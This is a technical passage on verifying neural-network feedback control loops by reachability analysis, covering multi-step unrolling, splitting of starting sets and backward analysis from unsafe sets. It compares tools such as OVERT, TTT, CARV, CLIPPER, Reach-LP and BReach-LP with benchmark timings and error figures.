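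Piecewise-linear functions can be written with max and min, which a mixed-integer program encodes with 0-or-1 variables, much as it encodes a ReLU. The plant and controller therefore fit in one program, which OVERT copies once per time step. To get a box, OVERT solves two optimisation problems for each state variable, one to minimise it and one to maximise it.

Unrolling the whole horizon would usually take too long, so OVERT mixes the two kinds of step. For a pendulum followed over 25 steps, it takes nine concrete steps, which supply the ranges over which to bound the plant's functions. It then computes the set at step 10 in one query from the starting set. The resulting box becomes the start of the next jump, to step 20, and a last jump covers the remaining five steps. Sidrane and colleagues chose such schedules by hand:

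| Plant | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Steps | Jumps end at steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 25, 25 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | 99 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 50, 50 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | just under 12 min |
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 25, 25, 25 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | 232 s |
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 100, 100, 100 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | over 18 h |
| Car | 4 | 100 to 300 | 10 | 5, 10 | under 15 min |
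| Car following | 6 | 3, 20, 20, 20 | 55 | 20, 40, 55 | under 15 min |

For both pendulums, the jumps made it possible to prove a safety property that concrete steps alone were too loose to prove. Sidrane and colleagues attribute the modest gain for car following to the loop itself. The gain was also smaller for the largest TORA and car networks, partly because these needed shorter jumps.

OVERT can also check safety without enclosing the final set in a box. It adds the unsafe condition to the program as a constraint and tests whether any solution exists. If none does, the loop is safe at that step. Avoiding the box loses less precision and was usually faster. For the largest TORA network, the time fell from over 18 hours to under 9 minutes. A solution may be spurious, however, because OVERT only approximates the plant's equations.

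### The cost of a long query

If each step adds m binary variables, an n-step query has nm of them and up to 2ⁿᵐ combinations. Suppose only three neurons per step are unstable and the horizon is 20 steps. The number of combinations then depends on the schedule:

- one 20-step query: 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸
- two 10-step jumps: about 2 billion
- four 5-step jumps: about 131,000
- 20 concrete steps: 160

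Solvers discard most combinations without trying them, so actual solving times grow more slowly than this. The number of unstable neurons also depends on the schedule, because looser sets make more neurons unstable.

Linear relaxations avoid the combinations. Akinwande and colleagues reran OVERT's verifier on discrete-time competition problems in 2026. On a TORA problem, it took 984 seconds and CLIPPER took 0.7. On the unicycle, it took 16,348 seconds (about four and a half hours) and CLIPPER took 79.1. Unrolling alone does not explain this gap, because CLIPPER runs on graphics processors, splits intermediate states, and takes concrete steps by default, with a symbolic query only at a step where the check fails.

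### Choosing the jump length from a time budget

A schedule that works well for one loop may take too much computation for another, and finding a good one by hand takes trial runs. Sidrane and Tumova's tool, TTT, chooses the schedule while it runs, given a time budget. It uses OVERT's encoding and works in two phases.

In the search phase, TTT computes each set directly from the starting set, with queries of one step, then two, then three. After each query it updates its estimate of the time per step and predicts whether a longer query would still leave enough time to finish the horizon. If not, TTT moves to the jump phase and covers the remaining steps with jumps of roughly equal length. For example, if the search ends at step 10 of 25, TTT makes jumps of 8 and 7 steps rather than 10 and 5, because ending on a short jump could leave a loose final set.

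The search repeats a lot of work because every query starts from the beginning. In return, the early sets are tight, which helps because errors made early have the most time to grow.

Sidrane and Tumova used a laptop to test TTT on four of the OVERT problems. The results for two car controllers over 10 steps are below, with error again measured as the ratio of computed to simulated volume.

| Hidden neurons | Concrete steps | Hand-tuned schedule | TTT |
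| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10.3 s, error 37.7 | 400 s, error 4.90 | 117 s, error 3.89 |
| 200 | 11.1 s, error 37.9 | 378 s, error 5.29 | 131 s, error 4.43 |

TTT took 65 to 71% less time on the cars. It took 21% less time on the smaller pendulum, with less error, and 24% less on the smallest TORA network, with about the same error. It reduced the pendulum's error by 40% when it took more time than the hand-tuned schedule.

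These savings are somewhat overstated. Sidrane and Tumova ran TTT with many budgets and then picked runs that matched or beat the hand-tuned error, but someone with a new loop does not know the right budget in advance. However, the comparison also leaves out the time spent on earlier trial runs to tune the schedules by hand.

### Refining only near the unsafe set

TTT is designed to make every set tight, although a loose set does no harm if it stays clear of the unsafe states. Rober and How (2024) use this observation in their tool CARV, presented in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*. CARV takes concrete steps, with bounds from CROWN, until a set touches the unsafe region. It then checks the previous sets, up to a maximum jump length back, and recomputes the current set from any that came from a symbolic query. If the result still touches the unsafe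 region, CARV returns to the starting set and rebuilds a chain of maximum-length jumps up to the current step. Verification fails only if the rebuilt set also touches the unsafe region.

Rober and How tested CARV on two closed loops. The first was a double integrator whose controller had hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 neurons. Its position and speed had to stay within limits for 30 steps. The second was a ground robot with three state variables, whose controller had layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons. It had to pass two round obstacles within 52 steps.

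| Method | Double integrator | Ground robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete steps from a split starting set | 20.79 s | 540 s |
| Symbolic queries only | 29.42 s | out of memory |
| Fixed schedule of jumps | 1.77 s, not verified | 9.71 s, not verified |
| CARV | 3.11 s | 9.32 s |

For the robot, splitting required 648 pieces and all 32 gigabytes of memory. The purely symbolic run produced 40 sets in 390 seconds before running out of memory. Those sets were as tight as the ones from splitting, even though the slack in CROWN's bounds accumulates. The same kind of bounds had failed after three steps on the disturbed cart-pole, so the number of steps that relaxed unrolling can handle depends heavily on the loop.

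CARV took only concrete steps until step 35, when a set touched the second obstacle. How much it saves therefore depends on where the obstacles are. Rober and How also enlarged both obstacles until each method failed. Splitting worked with up to 0.11 of extra radius, and CARV worked with up to 0.20 when its jumps could span 10 steps and 0.29 when they could span 24. No method that uses boxes could have worked beyond 0.33.

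### Unrolling with a camera in the loop

Controllers that steer from camera images have much larger networks, so even short jumps take a lot of computation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* again replaces the camera with an image-generating network, so one step consists of the generator, the controller and the plant. The generator also has inputs for variation in the scene, such as lighting, and each unrolled step needs a new set of these inputs.

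The analysis of the taxiing aircraft from the discussion of control frequency again rounds each computed set to whole cells. The baseline passes only the range of the steering command to the plant, and the aircraft can still reach 661 cells in the long run. Keeping the link between state and steering within one step reduced this number to 383, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 240. The computing time rose from 51 hours for one step to 3,955 hours for two, and the experiment did not go beyond two steps.

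Relaxations can also fail here. The plant's equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, and α,β-CROWN's initial bounds on that angle were so loose that they included 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. The taxiing results therefore come from combining nnenum, which analyses the ReLU network exactly, with a separate method for the plant.

For the braking car, the analysis could unroll three steps. At 20 updates per second, simulation showed 3,463 of the 10,000 cells to be unsafe. Of the rest, one-step analysis proved none safe, two-step analysis proved 384, and three-step analysis proved 2,669. One-step analysis fails because of rounding, as the taxiing analysis did at 100 Hz. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per update, while a cell is 60 centimetres long. Unrolling more steps reduces the number of roundings. It also took less extra computing than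 for the aircraft. At 10 updates per second, the analysis took 125 hours for one step and 374 hours for three.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settles every cell that three-step analysis left open, either proving it safe or finding a violation. The method simulates first, then takes concrete steps with splitting, and unrolls only for the cells that remain. Backward analysis from the unsafe set handles the last cases, so unrolling accounts for only part of the result.

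### When a longer jump gives a looser set

With an exact solver and the same starting set, a longer query gives a tighter set than a chain of shorter ones. But schedules also differ in the sets their queries start from. In the double integrator example, a two-step jump and one concrete step can reach step 3 in either order. If the jump comes last, the box has half-widths of 1 and 1. If it comes first, they are 1.25 and 0.5, which gives a smaller area even though the last query covers only one step. A single three-step query gives 0.25 and 0.5, better than either. Sidrane and Tumova also note that a shorter query can give a tighter set if it starts from a tighter one.

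Longer jumps also leave more time steps between their ends. A fixed schedule uses concrete steps to compute the sets at those times, and these sets must avoid the obstacles too. Rober and How tried jump lengths from 6 to 24 on the ground robot, and the fixed schedule succeeded only at 8. Shorter jumps enclosed the set too often, and longer ones probably failed because the concrete sets between them had more time to grow. CARV succeeded at every tested maximum jump length from 8 upward, since it recomputes whichever set touches an obstacle.

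Solver time limits can also add to the error, because a mixed-integer solver that stops early returns a valid but looser bound, and the next jump starts from that bound. TTT sets these limits because its time estimate assumes that solving time is proportional to the number of steps, when it can grow exponentially. In its experiments, a larger time budget usually reduced the error but sometimes increased it.

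## Splitting the set of starting states

Analysing several steps together removes some of the intermediate enclosures but does not shrink the starting set. Linear bounds on a neuron or a nonlinear plant equation loosen as the set they cover grows. Another remedy is therefore to split the starting set into pieces, analyse each piece separately over the horizon, and take the union of the results.

The pieces may overlap, but together they must cover every starting state. The union of the sets computed from them is then sound, because each state's trajectory is contained in the sets computed from any piece that includes that state. A tool that checks each piece separately can also accept pieces that reach the goal at different steps, which the usual test on the whole set does not allow.

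### Which errors shrink with the pieces

Suppose a state x between −1 and 1 feeds straight into a ReLU. The neuron is unstable, and its linear upper bound lies 0.5 above the true function at x = 0. A cut at 0 makes the neuron stable in both halves, so the bounds become exact. If 100 such neurons switch at points spread evenly over the range, cutting the range into 10 pieces leaves about 10 unstable neurons in each piece. The gap at each of those neurons is also about a tenth as large, so the total slack in each piece is roughly a hundredth of the original. The slack for curved functions also depends on the square of the width.

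In a closed loop, splitting the starting set once can determine whether the bounds diverge. In the earlier recursion, with L = 0.9 and κ equal to the current width, the bounds diverge from a starting width of 0.11. Cutting that set in half gives two sets of width 0.055, and each shrinks to about 0.005 over 30 steps. Both halves contain the state at the cut, so their final bounds together span at most about 0.011.

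Splitting is much less effective against wrapping. The 45-degree rotation makes every box 1,024 times as wide in 20 steps, whatever its initial size. Cutting each variable's range into m equal parts reduces the final half-width of each box from 1,024 to 1,024/m, and the centres of the boxes move exactly as the plant does. The true half-width of the union is 1. Getting the computed value down to 2 requires m = 1,023, or over a million pieces. Two more steps double the excess, so keeping the same half-width takes four times as many pieces.

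The same proportional rule applies when a tool passes only ranges from the controller to the plant. Splitting does not reduce real divergence.

### The number of pieces

Cutting the range of each of n variables into r parts gives rⁿ pieces. With four parts per variable, that is 16 pieces for two variables, 256 for four, 4,096 for six and about 17 million for twelve.

Only variables whose starting values vary count towards the exponent. The quadrotor problem in the ARCH-COMP set has 12 state variables, but six start at exactly 0, so halving the ranges of the other six produces 64 pieces. Disturbances can add to the exponent, because each step's disturbance is a separate quantity with its own range to split.

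The simplest strategy is a uniform grid, which Everett and colleagues tried in their first Reach-LP paper. On the double integrator, dividing the starting set into 16 pieces reduced Reach-LP's error from 848 to 19.87, and the run took 9.87 seconds. This was about a tenth of the error of Reach-SDP without splitting, in half the time.

The longer journal version replaces the linear programs with a formula. If the current set is a box with centre c and half-widths ε, the largest value of a linear function Mx + n over it is Mc + |M|ε + n, so no solver is necessary. This gives the same sets at least ten times faster. With it, Everett and colleagues got these results for the double integrator over five steps:

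| Method | Pieces | Time | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |

Reach-LP with 16 pieces was six times as tight as unsplit Reach-SDP and took less than a hundredth of the time. Reach-LP's running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, but splitting into 16 pieces reduced its error by a factor of 47. If the excess in each variable had shrunk only in proportion to the size of the pieces, the area could have fallen by a factor of at most 16. The larger reduction is consistent with the recursion above, in which smaller sets also grow more slowly.

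Splitting is harder with more than two state variables, however. For a quadrotor with six, using 16 pieces raised the computation time from 0.11 to 1.74 seconds, and halving all six ranges would take 64 pieces. Everett and colleagues also ran Reach-LP on a model of a space station component with 270 state variables, which took about 25 seconds without splitting. Halving every range in that model would give about 10⁸¹ pieces.

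### Cutting where the bounds are loosest

A uniform grid spends as much time on pieces whose bounds are already tight as on those that need more cuts. Everett and colleagues therefore also adapted a greedy method, which uses simulation to choose the next cut:

1. Simulate random starting states and draw a box around the simulated states at each step.
2. Compute bounds for the whole starting set.
3. Take the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated box.
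4. If all its sets lie inside the simulated boxes, leave it alone. Otherwise cut it in two, compute bounds for both halves, and return to step 3.

A piece that lies inside the simulated boxes cannot make the overall bounds too wide, so cutting it further would gain nothing. The procedure can stop at any time, because the current pieces always cover the whole starting set. The simulations only guide the cuts, so a missed trajectory can waste computation but cannot make the result unsound.

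Guided splits can help a lot in higher dimensions. In Entesari and Fazlyab's quadrotor test, Reach-LP finished with guided splits but timed out with uniform ones. If the bounds are loose everywhere, however, a greedy method has to split everywhere too, and it ends up with nearly as many pieces as a grid.

### Splitting again at later steps

Pieces that are small at the start can grow too wide later. Splitting them again at every step is rarely practical, since halving the ranges of n variables at each of T steps gives 2ⁿᵀ pieces. Over ten steps, two variables give about a million pieces and four give about 10¹².

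A tool can limit the count by merging the pieces after each step, drawing one box around all their images. It then processes rⁿ pieces per step, so the total work grows only linearly with the horizon. But merging brings back the wrapping effect. In the rotating square example, the smallest box around the next set is still √2 times as wide, however finely the tool cuts the square.

The simulation-guided method that Xiang and colleagues published in 2020 splits the network's input set at each step, but only to tighten the range of the control input. In the journal comparison by Everett and colleagues, it had an error of 70,218 on the double integrator and took 0.888 seconds. Replacing the splitting with one CROWN call per step, which also passes on only the range, gave an error of 654,556. Reach-LP without splitting keeps the link between state and control input, and it had an error of 1,590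 and took 0.017 seconds, so splitting the network's input is a poor substitute for keeping that link.

Harapanahalli and colleagues keep the pieces separate instead and cut only those that are about to become too wide. At the start of a control period, their algorithm follows a piece for a fraction of the period (a tenth in their vehicle test) and extrapolates its growth. Suppose the width limit is 0.2 and a piece of width 0.17 grows by 2% in the first tenth. At that rate it would grow by 22% over the whole period, to about 0.207. The algorithm then returns to the start of the period and cuts the piece in half along each of the n variables, which gives 2ⁿ smaller pieces. It also caps the number of successive cuts, so with four variables and two levels of cuts there are at most 256 pieces.

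The cuts also have two separate limits, because the tool has to bound the network over a piece and then integrate the bounds on the plant's motion. The network step usually takes more computation, so the algorithm can restrict it to the larger pieces. The smaller pieces inside a larger one reuse its linear network bounds, which are valid for every state in it. After each control period, the algorithm draws a box around each group of small pieces to compute the next network bounds, but it continues to integrate the small pieces separately. The box can therefore loosen the network bounds without directly enlarging the state sets.

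This division follows from the earlier error theorem. More integration pieces reduce the error from the initial width, and more network calls reduce the error from loose network bounds. Both matter most where and when the bounds grow fastest.

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a vehicle with four state variables and a network with two layers of 100 neurons, over five control periods. The table gives the computing time, the volume of the final box, and the maximum number of CROWN calls per control period. The width limits apply to the vehicle's position.

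| When the tool splits | 16 calls | 256 calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at the start | 1.85 s, volume 1.99 | 4.27 s, volume 0.80 |
| When a width would exceed 0.2 | 1.58 s, volume 1.69 | 3.33 s, volume 0.79 |
| When a width would exceed 0.25 | 1.24 s, volume 1.85 | 2.64 s, volume 0.99 |

Waiting to split saved 14 to 38% of the time and usually gave a slightly smaller set. Increasing the number of network calls from 16 to 256 had a larger effect on tightness, cutting the set's volume by about half, but roughly doubled the time. On a benchmark from earlier work, Harapanahalli and colleagues report 33% better accuracy than previous splitting methods in a quarter of the time.

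### CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues treat each split as a branching step in a branch-and-bound search over the whole closed loop. Their tool, CLIPPER, represents the plant and the controller in one graph, with a copy of both for every time step. It can split the starting set, the state set at an intermediate step, or the input range of a neuron, and it picks the split that it estimates will tighten the bound most.

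The graph needs linear bounds for the plant as well as the network. Standard bound propagation supplies them only for a fixed list of operations, so it has to break up coupled functions such as the unicycle's speed times the cosine of its heading. CLIPPER instead starts from a grid over the current box. At each grid point p it computes a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p), chosen so that flat pieces stretched between the grid points enclose the function. It then takes a plane of slope a and shifts it until it clears all the grid values:

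- lower bound: a·x + min over p of (L(p) − a·p)
- upper bound: a·x + max over p of (U(p) − a·p)

These two bounds are valid for any slope and can have different slopes, so CLIPPER tunes the slopes by gradient steps, much as α,β-CROWN tunes its own.

Cutting the interval from 0 to 2 at 1 tightens the linear bounds on x². With grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the upper bounding values at those points can be 0, 1 and 4, and the lower ones 0.25 less. If a single slope of 2 is used for the whole interval, the bounds are 2x and 2x − 1.25. The cut lets each half have its own slope. The bounds become x and x − 0.25 on the left, and 3x − 2 and 3x − 2.25 on the right, so the gap falls from 1.25 to 0.25. If a cut falls between grid points, CLIPPER extends the plant bounds outward to the nearest grid line, and the two halves overlap.

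To choose a split, CLIPPER computes the gradient of the bound at every node of the graph. It uses the size of the gradient to estimate the gain from each split, which puts state splits and neuron splits on the same scale.

Open-loop verification has no equivalent to a cut at an intermediate step. Suppose CLIPPER cuts the set at step 10 into two cells. Bounds computed for one cell hold only for trajectories that are in that cell at step 10. CLIPPER therefore restarts the concrete steps from each cell to get the ranges for later steps, then bounds the remaining steps in one symbolic query. Every trajectory passes through one of the cells, so the property holds if it is verified for both.

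To measure what intermediate cuts add, Akinwande and colleagues gave CLIPPER 96 pieces and either let it cut at any step or restricted it to the starting set:

| Problem | Starting set only | Any step | Ratio of final volumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unicycle | 86.1 s | 107.9 s | 1.4 |
| Attitude control | 2,272 s | 2,619 s | 1.7 |

The final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times tighter by volume. With four and six state variables, that makes each width only 8 to 9% smaller on average. The runs with intermediate cuts also took 15 to 25% longer, and the restricted version could have used that time to process more pieces. Intermediate cuts seem useful, but they don't change the scale of problem that CLIPPER can handle.

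### How CLIPPER compares with other tools

The main comparison uses forward Euler versions of the 12 ARCH-COMP problems. OvertPoly, an earlier tool from the same group, encodes the plant and controller as one mixed-integer program. Times are in seconds, and a dash marks an inconclusive result. An asterisk marks a specification that is false in discrete time. For those specifications, the tools only computed reachable sets.

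| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car following | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| TORA, sigmoid* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | unsupported |
| TORA, tanh* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | unsupported |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
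| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | unsupported |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | unsupported |

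CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems and CORA handled 8. Four of CLIPPER's ten and three of CORA's eight have false specifications, so CLIPPER proved six specifications and CORA proved five. The mixed-integer tools support only four of the problems, mainly because they need ReLU controllers, and CLIPPER was 3.5 to about 1,000 times faster than them on those four.

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on both navigation problems, and its final sets had the smallest volume on six problems, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason. The sets in these three problems rotate as the vehicle turns, and CLIPPER stores each one as a box, while CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the set. CLIPPER compensates with more cuts, but reducing wrapping this way takes a lot of computation, as the rotating square shows. On both navigation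 problems, immrax failed even with the starting set split into 225 pieces by a 15 × 15 grid over position.

The two navigation controllers have the same layers, but the robust one was trained adversarially, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. CORA, which also splits the starting set, took 36 times as long to verify the standard controller as the robust one, and CLIPPER took 8 times as long. On these problems, how the network was trained affected verification time at least as much as the choice between the two tools.

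The comparison with the baselines seems fair, except on car following. Akinwande and colleagues checked the baselines' settings against the tools' own competition scripts, and reran CORA after finding that one default setting had inflated its volumes. On car following, the competition setting made CORA crash, so they used a coarser one. CORA's time of 60.4 seconds may therefore be a poor measure of what it can do on that problem.

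CLIPPER can split neurons but never did so in these tests. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only 7 were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant's equations. CLIPPER's bounds on those equations are fairly loose. On the unicycle at step 15, breaking the equations into simple functions and bounding each one gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume but took seven times as long.

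Larger networks may need neuron splits. Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to the braking car with a camera, where three-step unrolling had left 3,868 cells undecided. They settled 1,116 of these, some with a braking-distance argument that needs no network analysis. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers expect the remaining cells to need splits inside the controller. However, as noted above, another method from the same group settled all of them.

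### What more processors can buy

Pieces of the starting set are independent, so a tool can analyse them at the same time. CLIPPER bounds many subproblems together on a graphics processor, and its competition times come from a consumer card with 12 gigabytes of memory. CROWN-Reach also splits the state space. Sasaki and colleagues write that its network bounds can run on graphics processors, but its Taylor models for the plant run on ordinary processor cores. The plant analysis may therefore limit how much CROWN-Reach gains from a faster graphics card.

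Parallel hardware divides the time by at most the number of processors. The number of pieces is still rⁿ, so g times as many processors allow only g^(1/n) times as many parts per variable in the same time. A thousandfold increase gives these gains:

| Variables to split | Increase in parts per variable |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 32 times |
| 4 | 5.6 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 1.8 times |

Splitting can extend the horizon by even less. If wrapping enlarges the excess by a factor of √2 per step, as in the rotation example, pieces 32 times narrower keep the same precision for ten more steps. With twelve variables, the same thousandfold increase in hardware extends the horizon by less than two steps.

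## Working backward from the unsafe set

All the methods above follow the loop forward from the initial set. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes every state from which the loop enters it within the horizon, then checks that no initial state is among them. Each backward step finds the states x with F(x) in a target set. The first target is the unsafe set, and the result of each step becomes the target for the next step back.

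### When going backward helps

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) gives an example in which forward analysis fails. A network with two layers of 10 neurons sets the velocity of a robot moving in a plane so that it steers around a square obstacle. The robot starts in a smaller square directly to the left of the obstacle. It passes above the obstacle if it starts in the upper half of that square, and below if it starts in the lower half.

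A forward box has to contain both groups of trajectories, so it also covers the obstacle between them. The forward tool Reach-LP therefore could not prove safety over nine steps. Splitting the starting set would help only if a cut followed the boundary between the two groups exactly. The boxes computed backward from the obstacle stayed close to it and never touched the starting square, which proved safety. This took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the failed forward attempt.

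The direction of analysis matters here because the controller pushes trajectories apart near the obstacle. If x(t+1) = 2x(t), forward sets double in width at each step and backward sets halve. In a contracting loop, forward sets shrink and backward sets grow. If x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), the states that reach [1, 2] in ten steps fill the range from 1,024 to 2,048. Backward analysis therefore suits unsafe regions that the controller steers away from, and is much less suited to regions near an equilibrium.

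Backward analysis also helps when the unsafe set is small and the initial set is large, because the calculation starts from the small set. The backward sets do not depend on the initial set, so one computation works for any number of initial sets, while forward analysis has to be repeated for each new one.

### Networks have no inverse

A plant without a network can often be run backward with a change of variables. For example, rotating 45 degrees the other way reverses a 45-degree rotation. A network generally has no inverse. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input of 0 or less, so an output of 0 puts no lower limit on the input. A layer with ten inputs and five outputs also maps many inputs to the same output. The states that produce a given command can therefore form a set that is unbounded or split into separate pieces.

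Most of the practical methods avoid inverting the network. They find a region that must contain the answer, bound the network's output over that region in the usual forward way, and use those bounds to rule states out. This requires a distinction between two sets:

- The backreachable set contains the states from which some allowed control input leads to the target. It depends only on the plant and its control limits.
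- The backprojection set contains the states from which this particular controller leads to the target.

The backprojection set lies inside the backreachable set if the controller respects the control limits. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), u can be anything from −3 to 3, and the target is [1, 2]. The backreachable set is [−2, 5]. If the network computes u = −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x, and the backprojection set is [2, 4].

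### Which sets to enlarge and which to shrink

Suppose a verifier can only show that the network's output is within 0.1 of −0.5x. The next state then lies between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1. For x in [1.8, 4.2], at least one value in that range is in the target, and for x in [2.2, 3.8], all of them are. The true backprojection set, [2, 4], is contained in the first interval and contains the second.

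If the target is unsafe, a sound proof needs the larger set, because the smaller set leaves out the state 2.1, which moves to the unsafe state 1.05. If the target is a goal, the proof needs the smaller set, because the larger set includes the state 1.9, which moves to 0.95 and misses the goal.

Disturbances create a similar distinction in the system itself. If the network's output is known exactly but a disturbance can shift the next state by up to 0.1, then [1.8, 4.2] contains the states that may reach the target and [2.2, 3.8] those that must reach it. With the network slack included as well, these sets become [1.6, 4.4] and [2.4, 3.6]. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on these may and must sets. To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, a tool over-approximates the may set and checks that it contains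 no starting state. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, it under-approximates the must set and checks that it contains every starting state.

### The linear-program algorithm

Everett and colleagues gave a formula for one-step under-approximations in 2021, but avoiding obstacles requires over-approximations. BReach-LP, the algorithm that Rober, Everett and How used for the robot, computes these for plants of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c:

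1. For each state variable, solve two linear programs to find its smallest and largest value, subject to u being within the control limits and Ax + Bu + c being in the target. This gives a box around the backreachable set.
2. Run CROWN over that box to get linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output.
3. Solve the linear programs again, but require x to be in the box and u to lie between CROWN's bounds. This gives a smaller box, which contains the backprojection set.
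4. Use the smaller box as the new target and repeat for the step before.

In the one-variable example, step 1 gives [−2, 5] and step 3 gives [1.8, 4.2]. CROWN has to bound the network over a range of width 7, although the true answer has width 2. Forward analysis avoids this problem because it already has a set that contains the network's inputs. BReach-LP can split the backreachable box to tighten the bounds, and step 3 then needs two linear programs per variable for each piece.

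An overlap with the starting set is inconclusive, as in forward analysis, but it can indicate a real fault. Rober, Everett and How trained a faulty controller that steered some states into the obstacle. The fifth and sixth backward boxes overlapped the starting set, and simulated runs hit the obstacle after six steps.

### Error accumulates backward too

Step 4 encloses the set in a box each time, so the wrapping effect returns. For the rotating plant, backward boxes grow as fast as forward ones.

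As in forward analysis, constraints that span several steps reduce this error. ReBReach-LP runs BReach-LP and then solves more linear programs in which the state must pass through all the later boxes, obey the network bounds at each step, and end in the original target. A longer follow-up, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022), introduces HyBReach-LP, which includes these constraints from the start. The paper compares the three algorithms on a double integrator over five steps, with a controller that has two layers of 5 neurons. Error is the excess area of the last box, measured against sampled states as for Reach-LP.

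| Algorithm | Time | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BReach-LP | 0.86 s | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 0.84 s | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | 1.43 s | 2.97 |

Splitting the backreachable set reduces the error further, but not to zero. Even with a 100 × 100 grid, some states remained that can reach the target by passing through the computed boxes but not the true sets. Guided splitting, which focuses on splitting pieces far from the sampled states that reach the target, reduced the error to this limit in 2 seconds, while a uniform 12 × 12 grid had not reached it after 5 seconds.

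The saving was much larger for a linear quadrotor model with six state variables. The coarsest uniform grid that proved safety had five parts per variable, or 15,625 pieces, and took 3,796 seconds. Solving the linear programs more efficiently and skipping those that could not enlarge the box cut the time to 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting with 750 pieces then cut it to 28 seconds.

This result is weak evidence about long horizons, because the first backward box already lay inside the unsafe set and the later steps could add nothing. The unsafe set is also limited to speeds between −1 and 1 in each direction, so the proof does not rule out flying through the obstacle faster than that.

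### Refining the region

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) addresses the overly large region in step 2. Its algorithm finds a set that contains the backprojection set, bounds the network again over that set, and repeats. In the one-variable example, the second pass would cover [1.8, 4.2] instead of [−2, 5]. If the slack shrinks in proportion to the width, it falls from 0.1 to about 0.034, and the new set is about [1.93, 4.07].

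DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes. If the target satisfies Cx ≤ d, CROWN can bound each row of C times the next state from below by a linear function of the current state. That function must be at most the matching entry of d, which gives one facet of the backward set without a linear program. On the same double integrator, DRIP's error was 371 times lower than the original BReach-LP's. DRIP took about 0.3 seconds and used no splitting.

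However, the polytopes can become complicated. Each refinement adds facets, and each step back keeps all the facets from the previous one, so in the worst case the number of facets is multiplied by the number of refinements at every step. Five refinements per step would multiply it by 3,125 over five steps. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei did not find this a problem in their experiments, but these had only two state variables.

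They also returned to the robot and its obstacle. With the obstacle split into four pieces and 15 refinements, the set of states that lead into the obstacle in one step shrank until it lay inside the obstacle. This proves safety over any number of steps, because a trajectory entering from outside would have to pass through a state outside the obstacle that leads into it in one step, and no such state exists.

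### Nonlinear plants and goal sets

For nonlinear plants, the follow-up by Rober and colleagues uses BReach-MILP, which gets piecewise-linear bounds on the plant from OVERT. It first computes these bounds over the whole operating region to bound the backreachable set. It then recomputes them over that smaller set, encodes the ReLU network exactly, and solves two mixed-integer programs per state variable to get a bounding box. The remaining error comes from the plant bounds and the boxes. BReach-MILP uses concrete steps, although symbolic steps can be mixed in, as in OVERT's forward schedules.

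The user has to supply the operating region. An obstacle's position doesn't limit how fast a vehicle was moving one step earlier, so without that region the backward set can include states the vehicle would never be in.

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on a version of the robot whose network outputs a speed and a heading. The method proved safety over nine steps, but the backward sets extended to the right of the obstacle, where they had expected none. This happened because the network represents headings as angles from 0 to 2π. A robot just above the horizontal axis had a heading near 0 and one just below it had a heading near 2π, both of which point right. Because a ReLU network's output is continuous, it must output π somewhere between those positions, which sends a robot on the right of the obstacle left into it.

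The proof still held because the robot started on the opposite side from the fault. Rober and colleagues note that if the headings had run from −π to π, the fault would have been on the starting side and made the system unsafe.

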